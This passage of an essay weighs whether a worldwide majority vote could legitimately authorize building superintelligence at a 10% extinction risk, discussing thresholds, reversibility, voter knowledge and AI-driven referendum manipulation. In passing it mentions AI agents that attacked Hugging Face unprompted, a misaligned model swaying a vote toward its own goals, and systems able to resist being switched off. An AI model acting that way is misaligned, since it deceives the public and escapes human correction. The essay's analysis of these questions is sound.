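But ordinary laws also cause deaths, and nobody asks for unanimity. Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995, and many states then raised theirs. Lee Friedman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the higher limits had caused about 12,500 deaths in ten years. Genocide is a poor comparison for AI because people who vote for it intend to kill the victims, whereas supporters of AI hope that nobody dies. A majority may have no power to override the right not to be killed deliberately, but it doesn't follow that a majority can never authorize a risk of death.

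Democracies have even imposed risks of death of about 10%. Roughly one in eight of the British soldiers who served in the First World War died, and Parliament had conscripted many of them. But the government could cite an emergency, and the law let men apply for exemption on grounds of conscience, whereas nobody could be exempted from a risk of extinction.

A person's complaint about a 10% risk of death would be about as strong if the risk threatened only her town, since it makes little difference to someone who dies whether everyone else dies too. From her point of view, extinction is mainly a larger disaster, but it also removes one of the reasons to accept majority rule. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they can campaign against it and win next time. If a speed limit kills too many people, the survivors can lower it, but nobody can repeal a decision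 after extinction.

The minority's lack of consent matters less as the probability of extinction falls. At one in a million, the risk is similar to ones that majorities routinely impose, and a fair worldwide vote could plausibly authorize it. At 10%, it's doubtful that a majority of 4.8 billion people has the right to gamble with the lives of the other 3.2 billion.

### How large a majority?

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A higher threshold therefore favours one of the options. The table shows what would happen to superintelligence after the 60% yes vote, depending on whether permission or a ban must meet the higher threshold.

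| Threshold | Most people the winners can overrule | If permission needs the threshold | If a ban needs the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just under 4 billion | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Two-thirds | About 2.7 billion | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Unanimity | Nobody | Stops | Goes ahead |

Goodin favours supermajorities for "big decisions" such as amending a constitution, and for protecting minorities. Risking extinction is a bigger decision than any constitutional amendment, so it seems that permission should require at least a two-thirds majority. Requiring unanimity would protect everyone who refused, but it would lead to Hansson's stalemates, since one person could block AI forever.

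Requiring unanimity for a ban would be much worse, because one company could then endanger everyone even if everyone else objected, which is close to the present situation.

### Does a ban need less support than permission?

Blocking AI also imposes losses on people who wanted it, such as patients who might have lived to see a cure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its plan gives up beneficial AI and creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though it argues that this risk is smaller than under the present course. So a supporter of AI could ask why 3.2 billion people who fear extinction should be able to stop 4.8 billion who want longer lives.

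In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects in general to majorities imposing their values on everyone else in the name of democracy. He points out that rules in a free society stop Christians from forcing other people to go to church. This is a good argument against letting a majority decide what chatbots may say about religion. But it doesn't help someone who wants to build superintelligence, because people can't each choose whether to face a risk of extinction the way they can choose whether to go to church, so any decision will override what some of them want.

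The losses aren't equal, however, because withholding a possible cure is different from putting people in danger. That difference matters less to a patient whose only hope is AI.

A better reason for giving priority to a world without superintelligence is that a vote against building it is easier to reverse than a vote for it. Suppose a voter would accept a risk of up to 12% for AI's benefits and thinks the risk is 10%, and that five years of research would show whether the true risk is 1% or 19%, each equally likely. Waiting, and then voting yes only if the risk turns out to be 1%, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 0.5%. By her own values, waiting is worth nearly three times as much as building now, before subtracting what is lost through delay. Unless that loss outweighs the gain from waiting, she should vote no today, even though she finds the present risk acceptable.

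This argument is weaker if research wouldn't settle much, or if humanity faces other dangers that only AI could remove. A no vote isn't completely reversible either, because the people who die during the delay won't come back, but the survivors can change their minds. A developer also can't claim that building AI deserves priority as the status quo because companies are already doing it. The ability to reconsider is what deserves protection, and the race to build AI threatens it.

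### Would voters know what they were agreeing to?

Many Americans have mistaken ideas about what AI can do. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", but no one had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so. Axios reported that millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction only when Coxon resigned in September.

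Better information might make voters more cautious. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Neither result shows that learning causes worry, since worried people may read more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at an event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 40–60% before anyone had spoken. That is about ten times the median among AI researchers, so interest in the subject doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

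The wording of the ballot could decide the result. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) suggests strong support for pausing AI and banning superintelligence, but Americans polled by CBS News the same month wanted only a slowdown. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to a ban, yet 82% said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled. A government that wanted voters to approve the risk could probably word the question to get that result.

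Kruger, in *Should we build ASI*, imagines a worldwide vote on a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. Real voters would have to choose without such figures, because experts disagree too much for anyone to honestly state the odds on a ballot. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that nobody can commit to something they don't understand. That is too strict if it means understanding every detail, since volunteers in early drug trials knowingly accept risks that nobody has measured. But those volunteers risk only their own lives and can usually drop out.

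People could also use AI to manipulate the vote. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a referendum in a large European country in 2029. Secretive backers use AI to draft a law for the mass deportation of migrants and to find people who will sign a petition for it. AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for the law in thousands of online forums, and a fake recording of a politician endorsing it spreads before anyone can debunk it. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Nobody tampers with the ballots, but the arguments are tailored to each voter and there is no common debate. The losing side could reasonably doubt that the result is what the public wanted.

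Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with chatbots shifted people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do. A vote on superintelligence would be especially vulnerable to this influence, because the companies whose future depended on the result would run the chatbots that voters asked for advice. A misaligned model might also promote a yes vote to further its own goals. Opponents of AI could use the same tools, so a no vote might be suspect too.

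David Altman proposes labels on AI-made political content, independent audits of campaign software, and a compulsory cooling-off period before any vote. He cites Qatar, where 90.6% of voters agreed in November 2024 to abolish legislative elections, only weeks after the emir announced the referendum. Requiring a supermajority would also help, because a campaign that could move 8% of the votes by deception would need about 42% genuine support to win a simple majority, but about 59% to reach two-thirds.

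### The case against asking the public

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it causes injustices of its own. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks things, and the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

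Much of this is persuasive for everyday questions about how a chatbot should behave. Even the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizens' deliberation, uses his paper to argue that many consultations are superficial because companies like OpenAI keep the power to decide. But his first two objections don't apply to a risk of extinction. People who may die because of a decision have an obvious claim to a say in it, and a vote on how much risk to accept wouldn't duplicate anything, since no government has set a limit.

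The objection about resources is partly right. India collected more than 640 million votes in 2024, so enormous elections are possible. But many governments don't allow free elections, so a worldwide vote would have to leave their citizens out or trust dishonest counts.

Voters could be short-sighted, for example about future generations, but experts have blind spots too. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Chauncey Starr argued that an engineer's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues reply to eight sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions, and note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.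 Himmelreich's preference for better agencies is compatible with a vote if the public sets the limit and an agency enforces it.

### What a vote could still achieve

A vote would make someone accountable for a 10% risk of extinction, even if no majority can justify imposing it. A government seeking voters' approval would have to publish and defend an estimate of the risk. Unless the catastrophe had already happened, voters could also punish officials who had hidden evidence.

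Permission could also expire, because a yes vote in one year may not reflect what people want in the next. Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). If the public gave permission in stages, the last vote before a system could resist being switched off would need the highest threshold.

Voters could also demand fair terms. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, suggests that some risk might be acceptable if superintelligence benefited all humanity, but objects that everyone will share the danger while the United States or China keeps most of the gains. A worldwide vote would give people in poor countries bargaining power they now lack, because developers would need their support and they could refuse it until they had an enforceable right to any resulting cures.

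The 3.2 billion people who voted no would still have a serious complaint, and might rightly say that the majority had no business risking their lives. But they could no longer say, as they can today, that nobody had asked them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that democratic institutions have authority because they treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. Someone who lost a fair vote could see that her vote had counted as much as Sam Altman's.
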